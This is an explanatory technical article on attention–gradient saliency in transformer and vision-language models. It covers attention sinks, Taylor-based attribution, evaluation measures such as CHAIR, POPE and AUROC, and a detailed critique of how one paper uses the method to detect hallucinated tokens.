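# Attention–gradient saliency in language models and the detection of hallucinated tokens

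## What do attention and gradients each say about a generated token?

Attention–gradient saliency estimates how much each earlier token in a text contributed to a token that a language model has just produced. It combines the attention weight, which measures how heavily the network drew on one token while updating another, with the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that vision-language models (language models that also receive an image) depend only weakly on their own preceding words when they write something false, and that saliency reveals this where attention weights alone do not.

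### Tokens, heads and attention maps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the logits to probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to generate the next one.

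In a vision-language model, the image is part of the same sequence. An encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, which usually sit between a fixed system message and the user's text (*Same Attention, Different Truths*, 2026). *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) counts n image tokens and m instruction tokens, so the model picks its k-th output token from n + m + k − 1 earlier ones. Most of these are image tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, has 35 system tokens and 576 image tokens, so more than 600 tokens precede the first word of a caption.

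Tokens influence one another only through attention. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. To update the current position, the head compares its query with the key of every position it may read from, giving each a raw score. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and after division 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

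An attention map is the table of all these weights for one head in one layer, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, because the later ones have not been generated yet. Row 1 therefore has one entry, row 2 has two, and so on, with zeros everywhere above the diagonal. This shape is called causal, or lower-triangular. A model with 32 layers produces a separate map for every head in every layer, and the maps can look quite different.

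### Two gradients with similar names

A gradient measures how much an output changes if one number inside the calculation changes slightly. If raising an attention weight from 0.20 to 0.21 lifts the logit of "dog" by 0.03, the gradient of that logit with respect to that weight is about 3. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the numbers in the calculation, without having to change each one separately.

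The input gradient is the derivative with respect to a token's embedding, at the bottom of the network. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses it to trace predictions back to words in the prompt. An embedding has many coordinates, so the paper takes the length of the gradient vector as the token's influence. This length covers every path from the token to the output, through all heads and layers. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 completes a description of a person, and the method attributes the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

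The attention gradient is more local. It takes the derivative with respect to one entry of one attention map, and a short derivation shows what goes into it. The head's output is o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where α is a weight and v a value vector. Write g for the gradient of the final score with respect to o. Then the gradient with respect to the weight αⱼ is the dot product g · vⱼ. It is large when the value vector of token j is long and points in a direction to which the score is sensitive. (The derivative treats each weight as if it could move by itself. In the running model, softmax would force the others to shrink.)

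Papers do not always distinguish input gradients from attention gradients. The arXiv abstract of *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* refers to "input gradients", while the abstract in the paper itself refers to attention weights and "their gradients". The introduction criticizes attention maps for missing "how changes in input tokens influence the final output", which is what an input gradient measures. However, the formula differentiates the loss with respect to the attention matrix, so the method uses attention gradients.

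An older paper, *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), computed gradients with respect to the input embeddings, normalised them and called the result "attention". In its worked example, a model wrongly wrote "12". The image had minimal influence at that point, and the "1" depended mainly on the token just before it. This result can't count as early support for the later claim about attention–gradient saliency, despite the close resemblance, because it comes from a single example and measures a different quantity.

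### Attention sinks, and what each signal misses

Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, a head has to distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant. In that case, most of the weight usually goes to the first token. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023 and named such tokens attention sinks. The first token is often only a marker for the beginning of the text, yet heads sometimes give it 20 to 50 per cent of their total attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

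When *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) removed the marker, the model still formed a sink at the first position within two transformer blocks, so the marker itself is not the cause. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the effect to the triangular shape of the map, which lets every later position read from the first token but lets the first token read only from itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* recounts an experiment that fits this explanation, in which a token in the middle of a text also became a sink when researchers blocked it from reading earlier positions. Vision-language models also have sinks on image patches that carry little information, as *BOS Summary* (2026) notes in its literature review, and earlier studies found such concentrations even with blank images.

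*One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that a token can take half the attention and still matter little, because the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. For example, a sink with weight 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.03 to the output. The word "dog", with weight 0.10 and a value vector of length 2, adds one of length 0.20, nearly seven times as long, although the sink would look much brighter on an attention map. The sink's short value vector also tends to make its attention gradient, g · vⱼ, small.

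Some sinks do affect a head's output, though. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that the value vectors of sinks, though short, have a consistent structure and act like a constant that the head adds to the output at every position. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) separates sinks with short value vectors from sinks with long ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. An attention map does not distinguish these cases because it is computed without the value vectors.

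A second problem with attention is that, by the middle layers, the vector at a given position has already absorbed information from many other positions, so a weight on the "dog" column no longer refers only to the word "dog". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, makes this its main objection to reading raw weights as importance. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier hallucination research that relied on the weights of individual layers. The later discussion of faithfulness tests covers the wider dispute over whether attention explains anything.

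Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a caption that Qwen2-VL-7B, another open vision-language model, wrote for an image of a room. The word "wallpaper" is correct and the word "blue" is wrong, but their attention maps for the two words look much alike. This compares only two tokens by eye, and averages over many tokens do show a difference. *AdaIAT* (2026) found that, in the layers it examined, attention to the image was typically 1 to 1.5 times as high for real objects in captions as for invented ones. Attention therefore carries a weak signal about hallucination, which is hard to see in any single map.

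Gradients have the opposite limitation. They measure how the output would respond to a change in the attention weight αⱼ, but not how large that weight is, because αⱼ does not appear in g · vⱼ. A token with a weight of only 0.001 can therefore have the largest gradient in its row if increasing its weight would change the output a great deal. Attention–gradient saliency multiplies the weight by the gradient in an attempt to account for both.

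A small gradient is also ambiguous. Bau Lab warns of saturation, where the function has flattened out and gradients fall towards zero even for inputs that matter. A simple case occurs in the usual language model loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, which has size 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. When p is close to 1, all attention gradients for that token therefore tend to shrink together, whatever the token depended on, unless a later step rescales them. Differentiating the logit instead of the loss avoids this effect. A raw saliency score can thus be low either because the context played no part or because the model assigned the token a very high probability, and the difference matters when looking for errors.

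### What counts as a hallucination

For text models, Binkowski and colleagues define hallucinations as fluent and confident outputs that are factually incorrect, unverifiable or unsupported by the input context. This definition covers false answers to general-knowledge questions as well as sentences in a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if those sentences happen to be true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, use the term "contextual hallucination" for cases where the input contained the right information but the model still produced something wrong or irrelevant. Saliency seems better suited to contextual hallucinations than to errors of general knowledge, since it measures dependence on the context, not whether the context or the model's stored knowledge is true.

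In vision-language research, the standard example of a hallucination is an object that the caption mentions but the image does not contain, which is easy to check with annotated photographs. *AdaIAT* collected captions, compared their object words with the annotations, and found 22,015 tokens for real objects and 9,473 for hallucinated ones, so about 30 per cent of the object tokens were wrong. Models also get colours, numbers and positions wrong, as with "blue" in the wallpaper example, but object lists don't cover these errors.

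### CHAIR, POPE and AUROC

Two measures common in this literature score the captioning or answering model. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018, which uses a fixed list of categories to find the object words in a caption and checks them against the objects in the image. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. If a model writes two captions that mention eight objects in total, and one of those objects is absent, CHAIR-S is 50 per cent and CHAIR-I is 12.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report 48.0 and 13.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 without any correction. A model can lower both numbers by saying less, so careful comparisons also report caption length and recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mention.

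POPE, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" Half of the questions concern absent objects, so a model that always says yes gets 50 per cent accuracy. Models are also scored on F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of present objects the model confirmed. The same LLaVA-1.5 model reaches 84.0 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 85.4. The first word of the reply is usually the part that counts, and the model has written nothing before it, whereas each new word in a caption can depend on all the text the model has already written.

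Researchers measure how well a detector works with AUROC (also written ROC-AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated case as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives two hallucinated tokens suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct tokens 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated token scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Saliency scores are ranked in the opposite direction, because the hypothesis treats low saliency as a sign of hallucination. AUROC needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common hallucinations are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare.

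## How is the attention–gradient product computed for one output token?

Zhang and colleagues call their version of the score LVLMs-Saliency, where LVLM stands for large vision-language model. To score one output token, a program runs the model forwards and saves every attention map. It then works backwards from that token's loss to compute a gradient for every attention weight, and multiplies each weight by its gradient. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 tables of these products, which the remaining steps reduce to one number.

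### From the forward pass to a single score

The forward pass is the ordinary one. Write A(l,h) for the attention map of head h in layer l, which has n rows and n columns for a sequence of n tokens. The program next needs one quantity to differentiate. Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σₜ yₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of vocabulary entry t. Normally y is 1 for the token under examination and 0 for every other entry, which leaves L = −log p, with p the probability of that token. The paper instead defines y as the model's own output distribution. With that definition the loss would be identical for every candidate token, and if the software treated y as a constant, the gradient with respect to each logit, pₜ − yₜ, would be zero throughout. The definition is presumably a slip, since the method only makes sense with L = −log p.

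The backward pass gives a gradient table G(l,h) = ∂L/∂A(l,h) of the same size as each attention map. The saliency of one head is then

S(l,h) = tril( |A(l,h) ⊙ G(l,h)| )

where ⊙ multiplies each entry by the entry in the same place, the bars take the absolute value, and tril sets everything above the diagonal to zero. That last operation changes nothing here, because the attention weights above the diagonal are already zero. (The gradients there need not be zero, so the mask would matter if one added the two tables instead of multiplying them.)

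Next come the sum over heads and the division by the layer's norm:

S̄(l) = Σₕ S(l,h) / ‖Σₕ S(l,h)‖₂

Zhang and colleagues describe this step as averaging across heads, but the formula uses a sum. The two differ by a constant factor, which the division cancels. The norm is presumably the square root of the sum of squared entries in the layer's table, but the same symbol can also denote a matrix's largest singular value, and the paper does not specify which.

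Finally, the program takes one row of each normalised table, P, and averages over a set of layers T and a set of earlier positions J:

score = (1 / (|T| · |J|)) · Σ S̄(l)[P, j], summed over l in T and j in J

The paper gives "middle-to-deep layers" as an example of T without listing them. J is meant to contain the output tokens written so far, but its lower limit is the number of system tokens plus the number of image tokens (611 for LLaVA-1.5). In that model the user's instruction comes after the image, so J as written also includes the instruction, which would make up most of J near the start of a caption. This conflicts with the paper's text, which treats the user's prompt as a separate group of tokens.

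Averaging over J also makes the score depend on the length of the text. The saliency maps of correct tokens usually show high values for recent words and lower values for more distant ones. Suppose the two most recent tokens have normalised saliencies that add up to 0.8 and all earlier ones have zero. The average is 0.08 when J has ten members and 0.008 when it has a hundred, even though the output token depends equally on those two tokens in both cases. The score is therefore only comparable between tokens at similar positions.

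When Zhang and colleagues statistically compare correct and hallucinated tokens, they replace the average with a single entry, the saliency of the immediately preceding output token. The paper therefore uses "saliency score" in two senses, and only the single-entry version avoids the length effect.

### What the product estimates

The justification for multiplying is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line. Hold everything in the network fixed except one attention weight, and let F(α) be the output score as a function of that weight. Following the straight line from the current value of α back to zero gives

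F(0) ≈ F(α) − α · F′(α)

and therefore

F(α) − F(0) ≈ α · F′(α)

The left side is the part of the score that would disappear if the head stopped attending to that token. The right side is the weight times its gradient. One backward pass estimates the effect of removing each weight. The alternative is to set each weight to zero in turn and run the model again. With 700 tokens, each map has 245,350 entries on or below the diagonal, so 1,024 maps would require about 250 million runs.

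Suppose one head gives three earlier tokens attention weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the gradients of the output token's logit with respect to those weights are 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0.

| Earlier token | Attention weight | Gradient of the logit | Product | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.05 | −3.0 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

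The first token has the largest attention weight, the third has the largest gradient magnitude, and the second has the largest product of the two. The first token behaves like an attention sink, with a large weight and almost no effect. The third could have a large effect if the head attended to it more, but its weight is very small.

The sign of the product indicates whether an earlier token makes the output token more or less likely. Setting the second weight to zero would lower the logit by about 0.70, while setting the third to zero would raise it by about 0.15. LVLMs-Saliency takes the absolute value, which discards the sign, and the third token ends up with two and a half times the saliency of the first. A high score therefore means that the earlier text mattered to the output token, but not necessarily that it supported it.

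The estimate can also be poor because a linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and removing a token may be a large one. The head's output changes in exact proportion to the weight, but later layers make the score respond nonlinearly. The saturation problem can therefore make the estimate too small. Suppose the score levels off as the weight grows, following F(α) = 1 − e^(−5α). At α = 0.6, the score is 0.95 and its slope is 0.25, so the product is about 0.15. Setting the weight to zero would remove all 0.95, more than six times the estimate.

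The derivation sets one weight to zero and leaves the others as they are, so the row no longer sums to 1. If a token is instead blocked before softmax, the remaining weights grow so that the row still sums to 1. In the example, blocking the first token would raise the other two weights from 0.35 and 0.05 to 0.875 and 0.125. To first order, the logit would then change by −0.06 + 1.05 − 0.225, a rise of about 0.77, whereas the product predicts a fall of 0.06. The two kinds of removal nearly agree for a token with little weight, but for a sink they can differ in size and even in direction. A test that masks tokens in the input therefore does not quite test what the product estimates.

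### From pruning heads to tracing words

The product was first used in transformer research to decide which attention heads to delete. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They scored each head by how sensitive the loss is to its switch. By the chain rule, this sensitivity equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. They averaged the absolute value of this product over the data, so that large positive and negative contributions from different examples would not cancel. They noted that their method is equivalent to a Taylor method for pruning neural networks published by Molchanov and colleagues in 2017, and they followed that work in dividing the scores by each layer's ℓ2 norm.

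This head score is closely related to the token-level product. At one position, the dot product of a head's output with its gradient g is α₁(g · v₁) + α₂(g · v₂) + …, the sum of the attention–gradient products in that row. In the three-token example, this sum is 0.06 + 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.61. The attention–gradient product thus divides among individual tokens what the 2019 method measured for the whole head.

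The pruning results give some support to the Taylor estimate. Michel and colleagues deleted heads in order of increasing score and could remove up to 20 per cent of the heads of a translation model, and 40 per cent of those of BERT, a model for classifying text, without noticeably hurting performance. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. However, the scores were averages over many examples, and errors that cancel out across a dataset may remain in the score for one token in one caption.

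*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), which compared several ways of choosing heads to prune, wrote the Taylor score in terms of each head's attention scores instead of its output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, then kept a separate value for every pair of tokens:

I(l) = | Σₕ A(l,h) ⊙ ∂L/∂A(l,h) |

They read entry (i, j) of this table as the flow of information from token j to token i. They studied in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and the model labels a new one. They applied the formula to GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 test examples from each of four classification datasets, and averaged the entries within each of three groups of token pairs. In the shallow layers, flow from the review text to the label words was high. Flow from the label words to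 the final token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, dominated in the deep layers.

Wang and colleagues then tested this account by setting the attention weights from the label words to all preceding text to zero. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's answers markedly, while doing it in the last five layers, or at randomly chosen other words, had little effect. This is good evidence for the shallow-layer part of the account, and it comes from the kind of removal that the product approximates. For the deep-layer part, they used raw attention and found that the weights on the label words matched the model's chosen label with an AUROC approaching 0.8, so attention was already informative in that task without gradients.

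Zhang and colleagues present LVLMs-Saliency as an adaptation of this work to text generation. They keep the core product and add normalisation by layer. The more important change is that they use the score for a single token, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over groups of pairs and many prompts.

### Why the token's probability matters

The derivation above works for any output score F, and the choice affects the numbers. With the loss −log p, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is

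∂L/∂α = −(1 − p) · (r − m)

Here r is the derivative of the chosen token's logit with respect to the weight, and m is the same derivative averaged over all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. An advantage of using the loss is that its gradient depends on r − m instead of r alone. If raising a weight lifts every logit equally, the probabilities do not change, and r − m is correctly zero even when r is large.

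The factor 1 − p causes the shrinkage already noted for confident tokens. Suppose that no other logit in the three-token example depends on the weights, so m is zero. At p = 0.5, the absolute products are 0.03, 0.35 and 0.075. At p = 0.99, they are 0.0006, 0.007 and 0.0015. The ranking is the same, but every score is fifty times smaller.

This would be a serious defect for detecting hallucinations. If a model assigns higher probabilities to its correct words than to its invented ones, raw scores will tend to be lower for the correct words, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Dividing by the layer's norm removes most of the problem. When all entries in a table share the factor 1 − p, the norm contains it too, so the factor cancels. In the example, if these three products were the whole table, the normalised values would be 0.08, 0.97 and 0.21 at either probability. The cancellation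 is incomplete because m also depends on the probabilities, and in low-precision arithmetic very small gradients can be rounded to zero before the division.

It also requires that the loss cover only one token. If we sum the losses of all the tokens in a finished caption and run a single backward pass, each token enters the sum with its own factor of 1 − p. One norm can't cancel all these factors, so the rows of confidently predicted tokens shrink relative to the others. A caption of 100 tokens therefore needs 100 backward passes, although they can share one forward pass.

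Normalising preserves only relative saliency. Suppose the previous output tokens have a combined raw saliency of 0.3 in some layer, and everything else, mainly the image, has 0.4. If we treat these as two entries, the norm is 0.5 and the output text scores 0.6. If the image's raw saliency then rises so that the second entry is 1.2, the norm rises to about 1.24 and the text's score falls to 0.24, although the model depends on the text as much as before. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as the model forgetting what it has written, but the score also falls when the model relies heavily on the image, as it should when naming an object.

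### Which absolute value, and which row?

Zhang and colleagues give two versions of the formula. In the main text, they take the absolute value for each head and then sum over heads. In an appendix, they sum over heads first and then take the absolute value, as Wang and colleagues did, and as Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did for vision-language models in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*. If two heads have products of 0.70 and −0.65 for the same earlier token, the first version gives 1.35 and the second gives 0.05. The second is the better estimate of how the output would change if every head in the layer stopped attending to that token, because the two effects would nearly cancel. The first measures the total size of the products, ignoring their signs.

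Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that both orders gave "quite similar results". But they averaged over many prompts, and cancellation between heads could matter more for a single token. Another appendix to the hallucination paper, written in reply to reviewers, describes doing the calculation for each head and then averaging, so the main text's version probably produced the published results.

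The row of the map that belongs to a candidate token is harder to identify. The formula uses row P, where P is the position the candidate would occupy. But the model computes the probabilities for position P from the vector at position P − 1, the last token already in the text. Row P exists only once the candidate has joined the sequence, and it contains the candidate's own attention weights. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, row P cannot affect a prediction made at P − 1. The gradient of −log p with respect to that row is therefore exactly zero, and the formula, taken literally, would give every candidate a score of zero.

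"Row P" most likely means the row that produces the prediction for position P, which belongs to the token at P − 1. Zhang and colleagues use this convention elsewhere in the paper when they describe LocoRE, their technique for strengthening attention to recent words. There, "query P + 1" is the query that predicts the token at P + 1. Wang and colleagues likewise used the final input token as their target position. If this reading is right, all candidates at one step share the same attention weights, so "blue" and "white" would differ in saliency only because their gradients differ.

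Another possibility is that the program appends the candidate, runs the model again and differentiates the loss of the next token. Row P would then have non-zero gradients, but the score would describe how the candidate's attention to the text affects the next token rather than how the text led to the candidate. The paper's pseudocode is compatible with both versions, since it calls a function named SALIENCY for each candidate but doesn't show the function's contents. Anyone trying to reproduce the results would first have to determine which version the paper used.

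Under the first interpretation, the immediately preceding token is the one at P − 1, so its saliency is a diagonal entry, where the position attends to itself. But most of the information that position holds about its own token doesn't pass through attention. It passes through the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to the vector already there, and no attention map includes that route. The single-entry score in the statistical comparison would therefore miss part of the preceding token's influence, possibly the larger part.

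The norm also depends on the layer. In the last layer, only the predicting row can affect the output, so every other row has a gradient of zero and adds nothing to the norm. In earlier layers, many other rows have non-zero gradients, because later layers use the vectors those rows helped to build. The same product in the predicting row is then divided by a larger norm. This alone will tend to give the last layers more influence in an average over layers.

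### Why standard fast attention has to be switched off

Most current software never stores an attention map. To save memory, it uses fused kernels, routines that combine several operations into one pass on the graphics processor. The best known is FlashAttention. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that the maps of a single layer with 32 heads take about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000, because their size grows with the square of the number of tokens.

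A fused kernel processes the keys in small blocks. For each query, it keeps the largest raw score so far, a running total of the exponentials, and a running weighted sum of value vectors. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel rescales the total and the weighted sum. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the total, which gives exactly the same output as ordinary attention. By then, it has discarded the individual exponentials.

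The attention–gradient product needs both the attention weights and their gradients, and a fused kernel provides neither. It does not keep the weights after the forward pass, and in the backward pass it goes directly from the gradient of the output to the gradients of the queries, keys and values. Automatic differentiation supplies gradients only for quantities that exist as separate objects in the recorded calculation, so the attention matrix gets none. The user therefore has to switch to the plain implementation, often called "eager", which computes and stores the full attention matrix in every layer.

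Several other default settings must also be changed. Text generation normally runs with gradient tracking off, and PyTorch, the usual library for this work, discards the gradients of intermediate results unless it is set to keep them. Computing the gradient does not change the model's parameters, so they can all be frozen, but the program must then mark some early quantity, such as the input embeddings, as requiring a gradient, or PyTorch will not record the calculation at all.

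Generation programs also cache the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new step computes only one new row of attention. This row is enough for the predicting position, but the norm in each layer then covers that row instead of the full table, so the normalised scores will differ from those of a full forward pass. The pseudocode in the hallucination paper uses a cache to compute the logits but does not specify whether the saliency function also uses one.

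FlashAttention stores the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator. Volodichev and colleagues use this to recover any attention weight by recomputing its raw score, and obtain entropies, sums and weights on chosen tokens without holding the attention map in memory. The gradient of a weight is g · vⱼ, where g is the gradient at the head's output and vⱼ is the value vector of token j, so a kernel could also recompute it block by block. In principle, a fused kernel could therefore return the attention–gradient product, but the statistics Volodichev and colleagues compute use only attention weights.

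## Why multiply instead of adding or taking the larger value?

The Taylor derivation gives one reason to multiply each attention weight by its gradient, but some other way of combining the two numbers might detect hallucinations better. Zhang and colleagues tried three alternatives in an appendix: adding the two numbers, taking the larger one, and feeding both into a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that returned one score. They saw no useful pattern in any of the three and kept the product.

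### The appendix comparison

They report that addition gave high scores overall, with many in the middle of the range, so the map looked "gray" and the key tokens did not stand out. Taking the maximum amplified a few high values but produced no pattern. The network gave what they call a rich distribution of scores, but its map resembled the one for addition, with almost the same colour across the whole lower triangle. They judged that the product separated important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

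The evidence for multiplying is a figure with maps for two words, "bed" and "child", from one caption of a room with chairs and a crib. The figure has panels labeled for the three alternatives but none labeled for the product, so readers have to judge the product from other words in other figures. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC or other detection score for any of the four rules. They do not say how they scaled the attention weights and gradients before combining them, or what they trained the network to predict.

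These omissions could account for the whole result. If the gradients kept their signs, for instance, the maximum would ignore every negative gradient, because an attention weight is never below zero. In the three-token example, it would return the third token's attention weight of 0.05 instead of its gradient of −3.0. If the network was untrained, its weights would be random, and a small network with random weights often behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. That would explain why its map looked like the one for addition.

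Comparing heatmaps by eye is also a poor way to judge which method is better. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven such methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They blocked the highlighted image patches one group at a time and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. Two methods tied for the best score, 0.336 (lower is better, and random patches scored 0.512), although their maps for scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. Most of the methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447.

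The choice of example can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) found that one version of the product gave poor maps for images containing one kind of object but good maps for images containing two, so anyone who had looked only at the single-object images would have discarded it.

A heatmap shows contrast among the earlier tokens for one output token, but a detector needs a difference between output tokens. The score for a hallucinated "bed" must be lower than the score for a correct "child". Contrast within a heatmap doesn't guarantee this difference and isn't required for it, since crisp maps could have the same average for both words and gray maps could still have a lower average for one than for the other.

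### The scale of the gradient

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the alternatives produced flat maps. The following explanation is an inference from arithmetic that they did not test.

Attention weights and gradients have different units. A weight is a share that can't exceed 1, while a gradient is the change in the output score per unit of attention weight and has no fixed upper limit. They are like a quantity and a price per unit. Multiplying five apples by two dollars per apple gives the total cost, but adding them gives a meaningless number that changes if someone quotes the price in cents.

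In the three-token example, the attention weights are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the absolute gradients are 0.1, 2.0 and 3.0. The table shows the result of each rule for these numbers, for the same weights with gradients a hundred times smaller, and for the two signals, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Scaling | Rule | First token | Second token | Third token | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
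| Original | Sum | 0.70 | 2.35 | 3.05 | Third |
| Original | Maximum | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Third |
| Original | Product | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.15 | Second |
| Gradients ÷ 100 | Sum | 0.601 | 0.370 | 0.080 | First |
| Gradients ÷ 100 | Maximum | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | First |
| Gradients ÷ 100 | Product | 0.0006 | 0.0070 | 0.0015 | Second |
| Both from 0 to 1 | Sum | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Second |
| Both from 0 to 1 | Maximum | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | First and third |
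| Both from 0 to 1 | Product | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Second |

At the original scale, the gradients are so large that they mostly determine the sum and the maximum, and both rules pick the third token. When the gradients are 100 times smaller, both rules follow the attention weights and pick the first token, which behaves like an attention sink. The product picks the second token at both scales, because dividing every gradient by 100 divides every product by 100 and doesn't change their order.

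Using the loss instead of the logit multiplies the example's gradients by 1 − p, which shrinks them a hundredfold at p = 0.99. Changes of this size are common, and the factor differs from one output token to the next. An unscaled sum would therefore give more weight to gradients when the model is uncertain and to attention when it is confident, so two words in the same caption would in effect be scored by different rules. Dividing by the layer's norm largely corrects for this in the product but cannot do so in a sum, where the factor affects only one of the two terms.

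If Zhang and colleagues combined raw attention weights with raw loss gradients, their sum and maximum may have been little more than attention maps. They had already found no pattern in attention maps, so the appendix would then repeat that finding instead of testing two new rules.

### "Both" and "either"

Rescaling each signal to run from 0 to 1 makes the two comparable, and the sum then ranks the second token first, as the product does. But the sums, 1.00, 1.20 and 1.00, are close together, so a token with a high weight and a negligible gradient scores almost the same as one with moderately high values of both. The maximum now ranks the second token last, because its larger value is only 0.66, while each of the others reaches 1.00 on one signal.

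Multiplying attention by gradient effectively requires both values to be high, while taking the larger value requires only one to be. Adding falls in between, because a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Multiplying seems better for measuring contribution, since a token contributes little if either value is negligible.

This difference could produce gray maps by itself. Suppose the two signals are unrelated and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three quarters of the sums then fall in the middle half of their possible range, while about 60 per cent of the products fall in the lowest quarter of theirs and only 3 per cent in the highest. On a colour scale, the sums would look gray and the products would look dark with a few bright points. The product would look cleaner even though both signals were random, so a clean map is no evidence that the bright tokens are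 the right ones.

*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) notes that sinks accumulate attention weights orders of magnitude higher than those of meaningful tokens. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.60 and a relevant word has a weight of 0.006. Dividing both by the largest weight gives 1 and 0.01. If we add weight and gradient, the word scores higher than the sink only if its rescaled gradient exceeds the sink's by more than 0.99, which is nearly the whole range. If we take the larger value, the sink always scores 1, and no word can score higher. If we multiply, the word scores higher when its gradient is more than a hundred times the sink's, which is possible when the sink's gradient is close to zero.

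Rescaling can also change the product's ranking of tokens, although multiplying either factor by a positive constant does not. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), a method for transformers that classify images, passes the raw attention scores through a sigmoid instead of softmax before using them to guide the gradients. A sigmoid maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, where softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With absolute gradients of 0.1, 2.0 and 3.0, the softmax weights give the second token the largest product, at 0.49 against 0.27 for the third. The sigmoid values give the third token the largest product, at 1.50 against 1.46 for the second.

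Addition works better on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the attention weight and the absolute gradient ranks the tokens exactly as multiplying the two does. A change of units then adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Where the product can fail

If either factor is zero, the product is zero and the token gets no saliency. This is correct for a zero attention weight, because the token contributed nothing to the head's output. But a gradient near zero may understate a token's importance because of saturation. On the curve F(α) = 1 − e^(−7α), a token with a weight of 0.60 has a gradient of about 0.10, the same as the first token in the running example. Both products are about 0.06, which is roughly right for the first token, but removing the saturated token would lower the score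 by 0.985.

A sum would raise the saturated token's score, but it would raise the sink's score by the same amount. No rule that uses only attention weight and gradient can distinguish the two, because it must give equal scores to tokens with equal weights and gradients. Distinguishing them requires more information, such as a second gradient measured at a lower attention weight.

In *GETAM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined maps from successive layers of a vision transformer. Multiplying the maps entry by entry suppressed most of the image, because a low value in any one layer cancelled a region. Different layers responded to different parts of an object (a cat's cheek in one, its body in another), so the researchers added the layers' maps instead. Within each layer, however, they multiplied attention by its gradient. Their choice suggests that it makes sense to multiply when two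 conditions must both hold, and to add when each piece of evidence can count on its own.

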